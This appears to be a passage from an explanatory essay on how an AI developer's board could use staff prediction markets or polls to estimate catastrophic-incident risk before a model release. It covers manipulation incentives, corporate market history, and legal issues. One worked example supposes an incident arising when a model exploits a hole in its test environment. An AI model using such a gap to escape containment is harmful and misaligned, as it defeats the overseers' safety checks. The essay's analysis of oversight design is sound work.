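In Hanson and Oprea's account, somebody has to profit from correcting the price. That may not happen if every trader has the same stake. Suppose all 30 staff are risk-neutral and believe 5%, and each would lose $10,000 if the price closed above 3%. The first to trade can raise the price from 1% to just below 3% and expect to make about $355. Raising it to 5% would add only $57 to the expected profit and would cause the delay. Nobody who stands to lose more than $57 from the delay will raise the price that far, so it stays just below 3%.

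The board would then know little except that staff put the risk at 3% or more. Someone who put it at 40% would expect to make $7,479 by correcting the price, which is still less than the bonus. In practice, that person would also have reasons other than money to speak up. Still, if the price settles just under the board's threshold, the board should suspect that the threshold is the reason.

An AI developer's staff probably don't all have the same interest in avoiding a delay. Most of them gain from the company's growth, but some of those most worried about AI joined to make it safer. If their stakes differ in size or direction, the first person whose stake is small enough can push the price past the threshold. Anyone who wants a delay would do so even if they thought the chance of an incident was only 1%. The board could not tell whether such a person was correcting the price or distorting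 it.

### Paying people to stop caring about the decision

The simplest remedy is to remove the forecaster's stake in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and wants the ceremony held there. Boutilier proves that the mayor can restore the incentive to report honestly with a payment that, when added to the forecaster's own benefit from each decision, gives a proper scoring rule.

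The developer would pay the test lead $10,000 on top of the ordinary market payment if the board delayed the release. Or it could pay the bonus on the planned date, whether or not the model was ready. Either way, the test lead would lose nothing from a delay and could profit only by forecasting accurately.

The developer has to know the size of each person's stake. If it pays $10,000 to someone who would lose $12,000 from a delay, the remaining $2,000 still far exceeds the $413 that a lie costs, and if it pays the same amount to someone who would lose nothing, that person now has a reason to want a delay. A sponsor that does not know the exact stake therefore cannot guarantee honesty. Boutilier shows that a sponsor that knows the stake to within certain limits can work out how far people might misreport, and can reduce the damage by making false reports cost more around the forecasts where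 its decision changes. When several people trade in sequence, the sponsor may also have to pay each of them more to make taking part worthwhile.

Compensation would work best for bonuses, which the company sets itself. It would be expensive for shares, whose value might fall by much more than $10,000 a person. It would not work for beliefs, because an employee who thinks a delay would save lives will not change their mind for a payment.

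Wüthrich and colleagues ask what the sponsor can achieve without removing the stakes. They prove that if a decision depends on people's reports and those people care about it, no finite budget can guarantee that the decision will be the one that honest reports would have produced. When the decision is proportional to the average report, the unavoidable error is at least roughly:

(total stakes / budget) × (sensitivity² / number of people)

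Sensitivity is how much the decision changes when the average report does. It appears squared because a more sensitive decision gives each person more reason to misreport and also makes any given misreport change the decision more. The developer could reduce sensitivity by responding to the pooled number gradually, for example with extra tests at 2% and a short delay at 3%. Wüthrich and colleagues also describe a payment rule that spends most of the budget where the decision is most sensitive, and nearly achieves this minimum for a range of decision rules.

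Under the formula, adding people reduces the error only if they have smaller stakes than the staff already taking part. If each new employee brings a $10,000 stake, the total stakes rise as fast as the number of people, and the error stays the same.

The board could also keep its threshold secret, so that staff would not know where to stop. Boutilier finds that an expert does not need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as they can check the decision afterwards. But with 30 people in the market, someone would probably guess the threshold after one or two decisions.

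### Limiting how far one trade can move the price

Huang and Shoham suggest a cap on how far each trade can move the price. Staff would take turns, and anyone who wanted to move the price further would have to wait for another turn. A trader who stops short of the cap has shown what they believe. A manipulator who claims to have extreme evidence will usually need the most turns, so the sponsor can close the market when only one trader is still moving the price.

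The simulated markets had two to four traders, including one manipulator whose presence the others did not suspect. When the caps were small, closing the market early could cut the distortion by as much as 90%. In most settings, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time. The caps helped less when honest traders also had evidence close to the extreme, because those traders then looked like the manipulator.

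This is a serious limitation for a rare event. An honest employee who believes 1% and a manipulator who wants zero differ by only one percentage point, and a cap of that size would let either of them take the price to zero in a single turn. The cap would work better against someone who wanted to create a false alarm, because a price of 30% is far from what most staff believe. It would do nothing about a test lead who stays silent. The rule for closing the market also assumes only one manipulator.

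A more familiar protection is to cap the total each person can stake. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) observes that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from markets with strict caps of this kind. That evidence is of little use for judging a market in which one executive could outspend everyone else.

### Letting outsiders trade

A trader from outside the company, with no shares or bonus, could earn the $57 that staff leave unclaimed at 3%. Outside assessors could fill this role. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR, to embed assessors at the company. These assessors see some of the evidence that staff see, and a delay would not reduce their savings.

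Rasooly and Rozzi found some support for this idea. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and in markets on questions that another site also priced. The researchers did not randomly assign these features, so something else about those markets may explain the difference. An assessor's estimate could serve as a similar second price even if the assessor never traded.

An assessor who bet their own money would have little effect on the price. With b at $10,000, an assessor with a risk tolerance of $200 who believed the probability was 5% would raise the price from 1% to only 1.03%. The developer would therefore have to give assessors a budget to trade with and let them keep enough of the profit to care about it. Correcting a price that was too low would take only a few hundred dollars at a time, but correcting one that was too high could take $16,000 or more.

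Assessors also have their own interests. They depend on the developer for access, which might make them reluctant to stop a release, and an organization that warns about AI risk may welcome a price that indicates high risk. An assessor who holds incident shares should not also judge whether an incident happened. If METR were the outside judge, for example, someone else would have to do the trading.

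### Forecasts that prevent what they forecast

Even an employee with no stake in the decision can expect to lose money by giving an accurate warning if the board acts on the price. Suppose an engineer correctly believes that the risk is 5% if the company releases a model and 0.1% if it does not. The engineer raises the price from 1% to 5%, and the board stops the release. This lowers the risk to 0.1%, so the engineer now expects to lose $396 on the trade.

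An engineer who foresaw this would not know what price to post, because no price is correct once the board has reacted to it. If the price is above 3%, the board stops the release and the correct price is 0.1%. If it is lower, the board goes ahead and the correct price is 5%.

The usual solution is a decision market, which has a separate contract for each option. One contract might cover the chance of an incident if the company releases the model now, and another the chance if it first spends three months on tests. The company cancels all bets on the option it does not choose. The engineer no longer loses money by giving a correct warning, but earns nothing from it either, because nobody finds out what would have happened.

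Cancelling bets also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose the true risk is 5% if the company releases the model now and 2% if it tests first. The market shows 1% for releasing now, which is wrong, and 2% for testing first, which is right. The board will choose the option with the lower price. A trader who knows the truth and trades last has two plans:

| Trader's plan | Price for releasing now | Price for testing first | Board's choice | Trader's expected profit |
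|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the wrong price | 5% | 2% | Test first | $0 |
| Also raise the correct one | 5% | 6% | Release now | $413 |

In the second plan, the trader, who does not care whether the company releases the model, makes a false bet on testing first. The bet costs nothing because the developer cancels it. The board then chooses the more dangerous option, and the trader collects the reward for correcting that option's price. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a fully informed, neutral trader can profit this way by causing a worse option to win. Chen and colleagues summarize the same work as showing that no scoring rule gives an expert a strict reason to be honest about every option if the decision-maker always picks the one that looks best.

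Yiling Chen and Ian Kash, with others, found that honesty is possible if the decision-maker chooses partly at random. The board would have to give every option some chance, including the one that looked worse. For example, it could choose the safer-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5%. It would then divide the payments on the chosen option by that option's chance of being chosen. Bets on the option with a 5% chance would stand one time in 20 and pay 20 times as much, so correcting its price would be worth $413 on average, whatever the trader did to the other price. The false bet would no longer gain the trader anything, and would lose money on average.

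The larger payments raise the developer's maximum loss. With b at $10,000 and an opening price of 1%, it could lose $921,000 on an option that has a 5% chance of being chosen, and $4.6 million if it cut that chance to 1%. Chen and Kash also assume that traders have no stake in the decision, so the scheme would not remove the test lead's reason to lie.

The greater difficulty is that the board must be willing to act on the random draw. One time in twenty, it would have to release a model that its staff had just called the more dangerous choice. If staff expected the board to back out, they would expect it to cancel their bets on that option, and the false bet would pay again. A developer could follow the draw for smaller choices, such as which of two monitoring tools to install first, where the worse option would do little harm.

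## What have companies' internal markets shown?

Companies have let staff bet on their employer's sales, deadlines and products since the 1990s. The largest study of these markets, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, covers Google, Ford and a conglomerate that makes basic materials. The published 2015 version calls the conglomerate Firm X, but the 2013 draft identifies it as Koch Industries.

Google's staff traded with one another through an order book. Ford and Koch used the logarithmic market scoring rule, in software from Inkling Markets. About twenty other organizations, including Microsoft and NASA, have used market makers of this type.

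| Company | Mechanism | Traders | Reward | Typical error, compared with in-house experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–2007 | Order book | 1,465 | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | 15% smaller |
| Ford, 2010 | Logarithmic market maker | 902 | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | 14% smaller |
| Koch, 2008–2013 | Logarithmic market maker | 57 | Recognition only | 4% to 5% smaller |

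Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't report the value of b at Ford or Koch, or how it was chosen. Google's spending is easier to compare with the invented developer's. Ten quarters of prizes come to about $370 for each of Google's 270 markets, not far below the $560 that is the most the developer should expect to pay. Google also needed no reserve, because a raffle has a fixed budget.

Ford's market faced the hardest comparison, because the company employs experts to make the weekly sales forecasts it uses to plan parts orders and production. The market did better than the experts over 13 weeks and six models, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. Google and Koch had no official forecasts for most of their questions, so the study compares market prices with the ranges that an in-house expert drew up when writing the question, perhaps with less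 effort than Ford's experts put into their forecasts.

Koch's result is encouraging for a developer with 30 staff, because prices were close to the true frequencies from the start even though Koch's 57 traders made only about nine trades per market. But 96% of Koch's questions concerned outside events such as unemployment or commodity prices, which no trader could influence and few would take personally.

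Two other companies tried different mechanisms, neither of which needs an automated market maker or a choice of b. At Hewlett-Packard, staff traded with one another. Chen and Plott (2002) found in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* that these markets forecast sales better than the company's usual methods, coming closer than the official forecast in six of eight cases. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven. Intel used a version of racetrack betting, in which the winners share a common pot. Gillen, Plott and Shum report in *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* that the mechanism's short-range sales forecasts beat the official ones 59% of the time.

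### Optimism about one's own work

Google's markets were too optimistic, mainly on questions about whether projects would finish on time, which staff themselves controlled. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that when the market price implied an even chance of a project meeting its deadline, the project met it only about one time in four. Prices on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no clear optimism, and prices on outside news tended to be pessimistic.

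Staff also have some control over whether an AI incident happens. The error on deadlines was about 1.1 in log odds. An error of that size would make a 3% risk trade at about 1%. The developer opened its market at that price, so the board would see no warning. Nobody has measured whether optimism about deadlines extends to disasters.

Members of the project team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet optimistically. They may have wanted to impress management, or they may have believed in their bets. Two findings suggest that at least some of the optimism was sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 percentage points, and the effect disappeared within two days. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also more optimistic than their colleagues. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suspect that some had not yet learned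 that company deadlines are goals, not forecasts.

Programmers and staff at the main offices tended to bet against the optimists and made money doing so. They knew the company well and had less reason to overrate any one project. An AI lab whose entire safety staff works on the same model may not have such a group. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets, also found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike. A shared mistake would produce the same pattern in the trading record.

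By the end of the period studied, the optimistic bias in Google's internal markets had essentially disappeared. Traders who had done well in the past bet against it, while those who had done badly tended to stop trading. This correction depended on frequent results. Google settled its questions every quarter, so overly optimistic traders soon lost their bets.

In a market on rare incidents, the same process would have the opposite effect for years. An engineer who correctly raises the price still loses the bet almost every year, and would be the one to give up if staff judged themselves by their results.

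### The opening price in practice

Ford also asked staff which proposed car features would appeal to customers in focus groups. Every contract opened at 50%, and prices stayed too close to that figure. Features that drew mixed support from employees never appealed to the focus groups, though their prices implied a reasonable chance that they would.

The opening price explains only part of this bias, which persisted after the first 25 trades in each contract, even where staff had traded heavily. Ford's sales markets used the same software without showing the problem, and so did most of Koch's, though Koch's prices on commodities, energy and eurozone politics were biased towards their opening values. Organizers at both companies had chosen their opening prices carefully. The developer's 1% opening price is harder to choose well because there is no recent record of catastrophes to base it on.

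Ford's features markets ran in this form for only about two weeks, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not tell whether the markets would have improved. Ford then began paying traders according to the closing price instead of the focus group's verdict. Traders paid this way are guessing what their colleagues will guess, and they may agree on a price that has little to do with what customers want.

### When the market brought bad news

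The closest precedent for staff forecasting bad news in a market comes from Siemens. In a 1998 paper, Gerhard Ortner described a market in which employees traded with one another on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Their trades implied a delay while the company's planning tools still showed that the project could finish on time, and it finished late. So employees can estimate the likelihood of a failure that official reports have missed. However, this question would settle within months, and a late project is a familiar setback for most software engineers.

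Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new line of work, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail. A senior manager told a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the team and the type of candidate it wanted, and made the hire that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management instead closed or restricted an internal market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, but they could not name it. The four cases are anecdotes, and nobody has counted the markets that forecast trouble and stayed open. Still, these cases are the nearest thing to evidence of how a board might respond to an unwelcome safety estimate.

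Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest three motives. A chief executive who expects poor results may prefer that nobody measure them early. Management may already know about the problem, in which case the market mostly informs everyone else, and some optimism among staff may be good for the company. Or the forecast may create inside information, which the company must either disclose or keep its employees from trading on.

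### Why companies stopped

Most company markets ended more quietly. According to Astral Codex Ten, Google's first, Prophit, wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Dan Schwarz, one of the engineers behind Google's second market, writes in an essay that gambling law kept the company from opening Prophit to the public and that the project ended in 2011.

The second market, Gleangen, solved the participation problem. In *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021), the market's organizers counted over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees. Like Prophit, Gleangen matches opposing bids. Successful forecasters gain the right to make larger bets. On the first 200 questions about probabilities, events happened roughly as often as the prices implied.

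Even so, the Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives paid much attention to Gleangen. Staff mostly used it to guess when they would have to return to the office. Prophit may have had more influence, since Bloomberg reported that managers consulted its results in strategy meetings (Harrison, 2008, *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success*). But no decision seems to have been formally tied to either market's prices.

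Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a branded bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of how staff had traded in its internal market. These were small, inexpensive decisions that the company could later reverse.

*Have Corporate Prediction Markets Had Their Heyday?* (Wolfram, 2015) draws on interviews with several dozen executives about why so few companies had adopted these markets. The most common obstacles were managers' lack of trust in the markets and their greater interest in big data and social media. Low participation is a weaker explanation. *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Schwarz, 2026) describes the trials inside Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies as small, but at Koch, where a senior manager had started the market, 57 of the 58 people invited took part for no money. People seem to trade when they can see that management cares,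 and an AI developer's board could show that it cares by saying in advance what it would do at each price.

### Thirty colleagues who can guess who traded

Companies set up these markets partly because employees believe that bosses punish people who bring bad news. That belief matters more than the subsidy. For example, an engineer who earns $300,000 a year might see a one-in-a-thousand chance that a reputation for alarmism will cost them a year's pay. Their expected loss is $300, over twice the $132 they expect to make by moving the price from 1% to 3%.

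Anonymous trading would help in a large market, but in a team of 30 the timing of a trade can identify the trader. If only three people know that a containment test failed this morning, and the price triples by lunchtime, their manager will suspect one of them. The developer could show the price only once a week or at the end of each quarter, so that nobody could link a move to a particular test, but the board would then learn of urgent problems later.

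Adding random noise to the price to hide individual trades costs the sponsor money, because the noise creates false prices that traders can profit from correcting. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* proves that, under general conditions, an automated market maker cannot both limit its losses and keep individual trades private, unless the privacy protection weakens very quickly as people trade.

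Anonymity conflicts with other things a developer needs. Koch rewarded its best forecasters by publicizing their names. Investigators would need the trading records if they suspected sabotage. Publishing each trader's stake might help colleagues interpret a suspicious price, but only if they knew who was trading. A reasonable compromise is for an outside firm to run the market, keep the names, and release them only to investigators after an incident. Staff would have to believe that the firm would refuse their employer's requests for names, even though the employer would be paying its fees.

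### A written probability of disaster

A market keeps a dated record of what staff thought the risk was. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents if they are relevant and not privileged, and the price history of the developer's market would be highly relevant after an incident. A plaintiff arguing that an incident was foreseeable, as California does in its lawsuit against OpenAI, would have a stronger case if a jury could see that employees had put the risk at 5% on the day of release.

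The pooled estimate could also be used in negligence cases. In a 1947 opinion still taught in American law schools, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts rarely do this calculation because nobody knows the probability, but a lawyer could try it with a pooled estimate. If a $20 million delay would have prevented an incident costing $1 billion, the developer was negligent under Hand's test at a probability of 5%, where the expected harm is $50 million, but not at 1%, where it is $10 million.

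Forgoing a market, as a company lawyer might therefore advise, is less safe than it looks. Employees still write down their fears in messages, test reports and public posts such as Evan Hubinger's, and a plaintiff can quote the most frightening of them. A pooled estimate of 1.8% might be the company's best defence against an email in which one employee estimates 20%. If the company did run a market, it could not count on legal privilege to keep the price confidential, because privilege protects requests for legal advice, and a board that uses the price to decide on releases is making a business decision.

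Securities law creates a second problem. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said in *My Conversation with Hal Varian* (Cowen, 2019) that the questions Google most wanted to ask were too sensitive. He said that if a few people know about a planned acquisition and the company opens a market on it, "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". For this reason, Google left its most important financial goals, such as revenue from advertising auctions, out of Prophit. Its markets still covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals.

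A market on catastrophe would be at least as sensitive once a developer had public shareholders, and Anthropic filed for a share offering in 2026. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the United States Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely incident can matter if it is large enough. If an incident would wipe out the company, a rise in its probability from 1% to 5% should lower the shares' value by about 4%.

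That does not oblige a company to publish every movement in an internal price. But a prospectus that called a serious incident remote while the company's own staff put its probability at 5% would expose the company to a claim that it had misled investors. The company might also have to stop employees who could see the price from buying or selling its shares. A board could reduce these risks by showing the price only to a small group, but traders outside that group could then no longer use it to learn from one another.

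Betting may also raise legal questions. Ford could not offer prizes to staff outside the United States, and the companies in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study rewarded staff with raffle tickets or praise. None asked an employee to deposit $9,163 of their own money, as the product manager in the invented market had to. A developer that wanted staff to bet real money would need advice on gambling and derivatives law before it chose b.

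### What technology employees do on public sites

Some evidence about what staff know comes from markets where their employers would rather they didn't trade. The bets on the release of GPT-5.2 were small, and nobody has tied them to OpenAI's staff.

In a larger case, one Polymarket account bet in December 2025 on 23 questions about the year's most popular Google searches and got 22 right, according to Brattle's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that the account had deposited $3 million and made $1.15 million in under a day. The account had earlier won more than $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. Observers suspected that the owner had access to Google's data, but a winning record alone does not prove it.

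US authorities have since arrested a Google information security engineer, in May 2026, whom they accuse of using inside information to make over $1 million from bets on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer's lawyers asked for the case to be dismissed in September. No court had accepted the accusation by then. Betting sites, like employers, have been trying to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

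If the suspicions are right, some employees will risk their jobs and prison to trade on what they know. This is weak evidence about whether they would reveal a safety problem. An insider can look up search rankings and launch dates, and bets on them settle within days. In one of the 23 bets, a share bought for about 5 cents paid $1. An engineer who has seen a failed containment test knows only that a rare event has become somewhat more likely, and will probably lose a bet on it.

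The information also tends to reach public prices late. Brattle describes a contract on María Corina Machado winning the Nobel Peace Prize, whose price rose from 3.6% to over 70% within 90 minutes on the evening before the announcement. Traders can profit from a few hours' notice, but a board deciding whether to release a model needs the warning months earlier.

### From sales and deadlines to catastrophes

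Almost everything companies have learned from internal markets concerns frequent events, such as car sales and missed project deadlines. At Google and Koch, outcomes priced below 20% happened slightly more often than their prices implied, so a low price may slightly understate the risk. The study groups prices into bands five percentage points wide, which puts contracts priced at 1% and 3% in the same band. It therefore cannot show whether staff can tell those two risks apart, even with 70,000 trades at Google.

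Catastrophic AI incidents are hard to forecast because of their subject as well as their low probability. In *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz tells Collier in an interview that the best forecasters do not do much better than chance on questions about the future of AI, but come closer to perfection on the economy. He also doubts that public markets give early warning, because their prices become interesting only after many people have started to trade, when the danger is already in the news. An AI developer's staff know more about their own models than outside forecasters do, and a subsidy can encourage the first trade before many people join the market. No company has yet tested whether these advantages are enough to overcome the problems Schwarz describes.

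A developer could measure its staff's optimism before relying on their prices by first running markets on safety projects with deadlines, such as repairing a monitoring tool or finishing a containment test. If staff were as optimistic as Google's, with projects priced at 50% finishing on time only a quarter of the time, about 23 such questions would give odds of 20 to 1 that the prices were too high. The developer could ask that many in a year. It would then know how far to distrust its staff's prices on deadlines, but would still have to guess how much of the same optimism was in their price for a catastrophe.

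## Would asking the same staff directly do as well?

The developer could skip the market and ask each of its 30 staff, privately and on the same day, how likely the incident is within 12 months. It would combine their answers with a formula, and could score each answer after the 12 months. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, so an AI developer can collect such answers.

A direct survey would have to ask staff for a probability and define the incident as precisely as the contract does. For its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and 64% feared job losses. That figure shows how many people worry, but a board also needs to know how likely they think the harm is.

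### Two worried people out of thirty

Suppose 28 of the staff put the risk at 1% and the other two put it at 40%. The poll's result depends on the formula:

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% |
| Average of log odds | 1.3% |
| Mean | 3.6% |

The median would still be 1% if the two had answered 99%, while about three-quarters of the 3.6% mean comes from their answers. If they have seen a failed test that nobody else knows about, even 3.6% may be far too low, but if they are always this pessimistic, 1% may be about right.

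A market would weight the two by the money they commit. Suppose each has a risk tolerance of $2,000, ten times that of their colleagues. Under the earlier pooling formula, a market that opens at 1% with b at $10,000 would settle at 2.3%, or at 5.5% if the subsidy were too small to matter. If the two instead had ten times their colleagues' budget, and everyone grew more cautious as their money ran down, the price would be about 17%.

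A board that saw only the 2.3% price could not tell which beliefs had produced it. The market would settle at the same price if all 30 staff had a tolerance of $200 and believed the risk was 9%. A poll would show the board whether all the staff held that belief or only two people were worried, and the board could ask those two for their reasons.

A sealed poll has a different weakness, because nobody can build on a colleague's answer. In the earlier puzzle, an incident requires both a hole in the test environment and a model that would use it. An engineer who has found the hole answers 10%, and so does an analyst who knows that the model would use one. Their average is 10%, although an incident is certain. Even treating the answers as separate evidence and multiplying the odds accordingly would give only 55%. In a market, the analyst could see the engineer's trade and raise the price to 100%.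 Whoever runs the poll could get the same result by asking for reasons, circulating them without names and then asking again.

### Polls against markets in the laboratory

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared a repeated poll with Hanson's market scoring rule. Groups of three students at the California Institute of Technology each saw a few flips of a coin that came up heads either 20% or 40% of the time, then forecast another flip. In a harder version, they forecast three linked coins, with eight possible outcomes. In the poll, everyone reported probabilities five times and saw the group's average after each round. The table shows the average distance between each group's forecast and the forecast supported by all the flips combined.

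| Method | One coin | Three linked coins |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated poll | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Order-book market | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The poll did better than the market scoring rule in both versions, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the first version about one time in ten, and as large as the one in the second about one time in three. None of the methods did well. Even the poll beat an informed starting forecast in only 41% of rounds with one coin and 31% with three.

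Healy and colleagues think the poll did well partly because one person's mistake had less effect on the group's forecast. With one coin, they found that the last report in the poll was worse than average 28 times, but the group's forecast was worse than average only eight times. Under the market scoring rule, the last report is the group's forecast, so both counts were 18.

The poll also paid everyone according to the final average, so nobody could profit from misleading the others. Three people appeared to misreport to correct themselves later, compared with five under the market scoring rule and 14 in the order-book market. But shared payment would not protect the developer from people with other motives. If 29 staff answered 5% and the test lead, with a bonus at stake, answered 1%, the average would fall to 4.9%. With b at $10,000, the false answer would cost the test lead 19 cents, compared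 with $413 if the developer scored each person separately.

Markets have a clearer advantage when there are many linked questions. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) compared several kinds of market with individual reports to a scoring rule, combined in two ways. Its larger test gave six people eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 combinations of answers. In a blog post, *At Loooooong Last*, Hanson recalls that the market maker covering every combination was the most accurate of the trading methods. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, likewise reports that both combinatorial designs tested on students beat a market that took only separate bets on each event. These last two accounts compare markets with other markets, so they don't show that a market beats a well-combined poll.

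The developer's ten safety questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and few engineers would fill in a form that asked for a probability for each. In a market, they could bet on only the one or two links between questions that they knew about. A market with a single contract on one incident doesn't have this advantage over a form.

### A larger test on world events

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years, using either order-book markets or polls. In both years, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But the polls were more accurate when people worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and successful forecasters, then adjusted the combined probability. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions,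 which is encouraging for using polls to make a 12-month forecast.

Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the comparison excluded the "superforecasters", the top 2% of the tournament's thousands of participants, so their forecasts do not explain why the polls did better.

Market traders may still differ from people who answer polls. In the tournament's third year, one of the competing university teams removed that difference by asking 535 traders to state their own probability each time they placed an order. The team then compared those probabilities with market prices on 113 questions, using the Brier score. This score adds up squared errors, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

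| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
| Also weighting people by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The full formula's lead over the market was small enough that it could have been chance. But averaging its forecast with the market price was significantly more accurate than using the price alone, so the traders knew things that the price did not reflect. Their stated beliefs were more accurate than prices when a question had months to run, but less accurate just before it closed. The market also gave a few people much of the influence, with the ten busiest traders accounting for 44% of the shares ordered.

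Other comparisons suggest that the choice of method often matters less than advocates of markets might expect. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, found that betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls in forecasting thousands of American football games. More recently, Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with Polymarket on central banks' interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159, and did better on 76% of days. However, Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, and a selected group may beat a public market because of who is in it rather than how it pools their opinions.

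### Formulas made for more likely events

The formula that worked on world events could badly mislead the developer. Its last step doubles the log odds, which moves every forecast away from 50%. That makes sense when cautious people give answers too close to 50%, but it would turn a staff estimate of 5% into 0.28%, and the developer would be reassured by an estimate that should have worried it.

The developer could instead double the distance, in log-odds, between its own starting estimate and the staff's answer. With a starting estimate of 1%, an answer of 5% would become 22%. That is about right if the staff's answers rest on two unrelated failed tests, but far too high if everyone has read the same log, so the poll would need to ask people what their answers are based on.

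The other two steps also fit poorly. Keeping only the most recent fifth of 30 answers leaves six people, who may not include anyone from the containment team. Weighting people by past accuracy requires a track record, which staff could build within a few years only by forecasting lesser incidents. Until they have one, the developer has little reason to give anyone more weight than their colleagues, unless it knows that someone has seen better evidence.

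### Paying for the answers

An unpaid poll costs almost nothing, but it does not penalize staff for misstating their estimates. The tournament did not pay its traders for the accuracy of their stated beliefs either, but unlike staff whose shares or bonuses depend on the answer, they had no reason to misstate the chance of, say, North Korea testing a rocket.

Scoring the answers would bring back the same penalty as in the market. With b at $10,000, the test lead would again lose $413 on average by answering 1% instead of 5%, and would again keep a $10,000 bonus. But the poll doesn't let the test lead stay silent. To hide a failed test, the lead would have to write down a false number, and some people who would happily leave a price alone would hesitate to do that.

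A scored poll also costs much more than a market with the same b, because the developer pays for the same information 30 times. If it scored every answer against its own 1% estimate, it could lose $1.38 million, compared with $46,052 in the market. To cap its loss at $46,052, it would have to cut b to about $333 a person, and correcting the estimate from 1% to 5% would then be worth only $14 to each of them.

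The subsidy would affect the poll's number too. Suppose all 30 staff put the chance of an incident at 5% and each has a risk tolerance of $200. Under this scoring, an answer of 1% carries no risk, because it pays nothing whatever happens. Cautious staff would compromise between 1% and 5%, and each would answer 1.8%, which is where the market settled with the same maximum loss. If the developer used the plain logarithmic rule from the single-employee example, the riskless answer would be 50%, and the same staff would answer 25%.

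Points or praise would avoid this distortion, since nobody would have to risk their savings. The answers might be less careful, as Armantier and Treich found when they replaced scored payments with a flat fee. Averaging 30 people's answers evens out some carelessness, but not the bias from a shared wish to avoid a delay.

### Keeping both

A poll protects staff better in one respect. If everyone answers on the same day, the timing of an answer doesn't reveal who gave it, whereas people could identify a containment engineer from a market price that moved an hour after a failed test. But a poll of 30 staff also leaves 30 written estimates instead of a single price. If two of those estimates were 40%, a plaintiff's lawyer would focus on them after an incident.

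The developer could poll staff first and open the market at their combined answer. If everyone said 5%, the market would open there, and the subsidy would no longer hold the price down near the developer's own guess. But staff who planned to trade would have a reason to answer low. If they all said 1%, the first to trade could expect to make $413 by correcting the price to 5%.

A simpler design copies the tournament and adds a box to the trading page where traders enter their own probability of an incident. An engineer who bought incident shares and stopped when the price reached 1.8% could then tell the board that their estimate was 5% and that they had stopped to avoid risking more money. Staff who never trade would not see the box, so the developer would still need to ask everyone for their estimate a few times a year.
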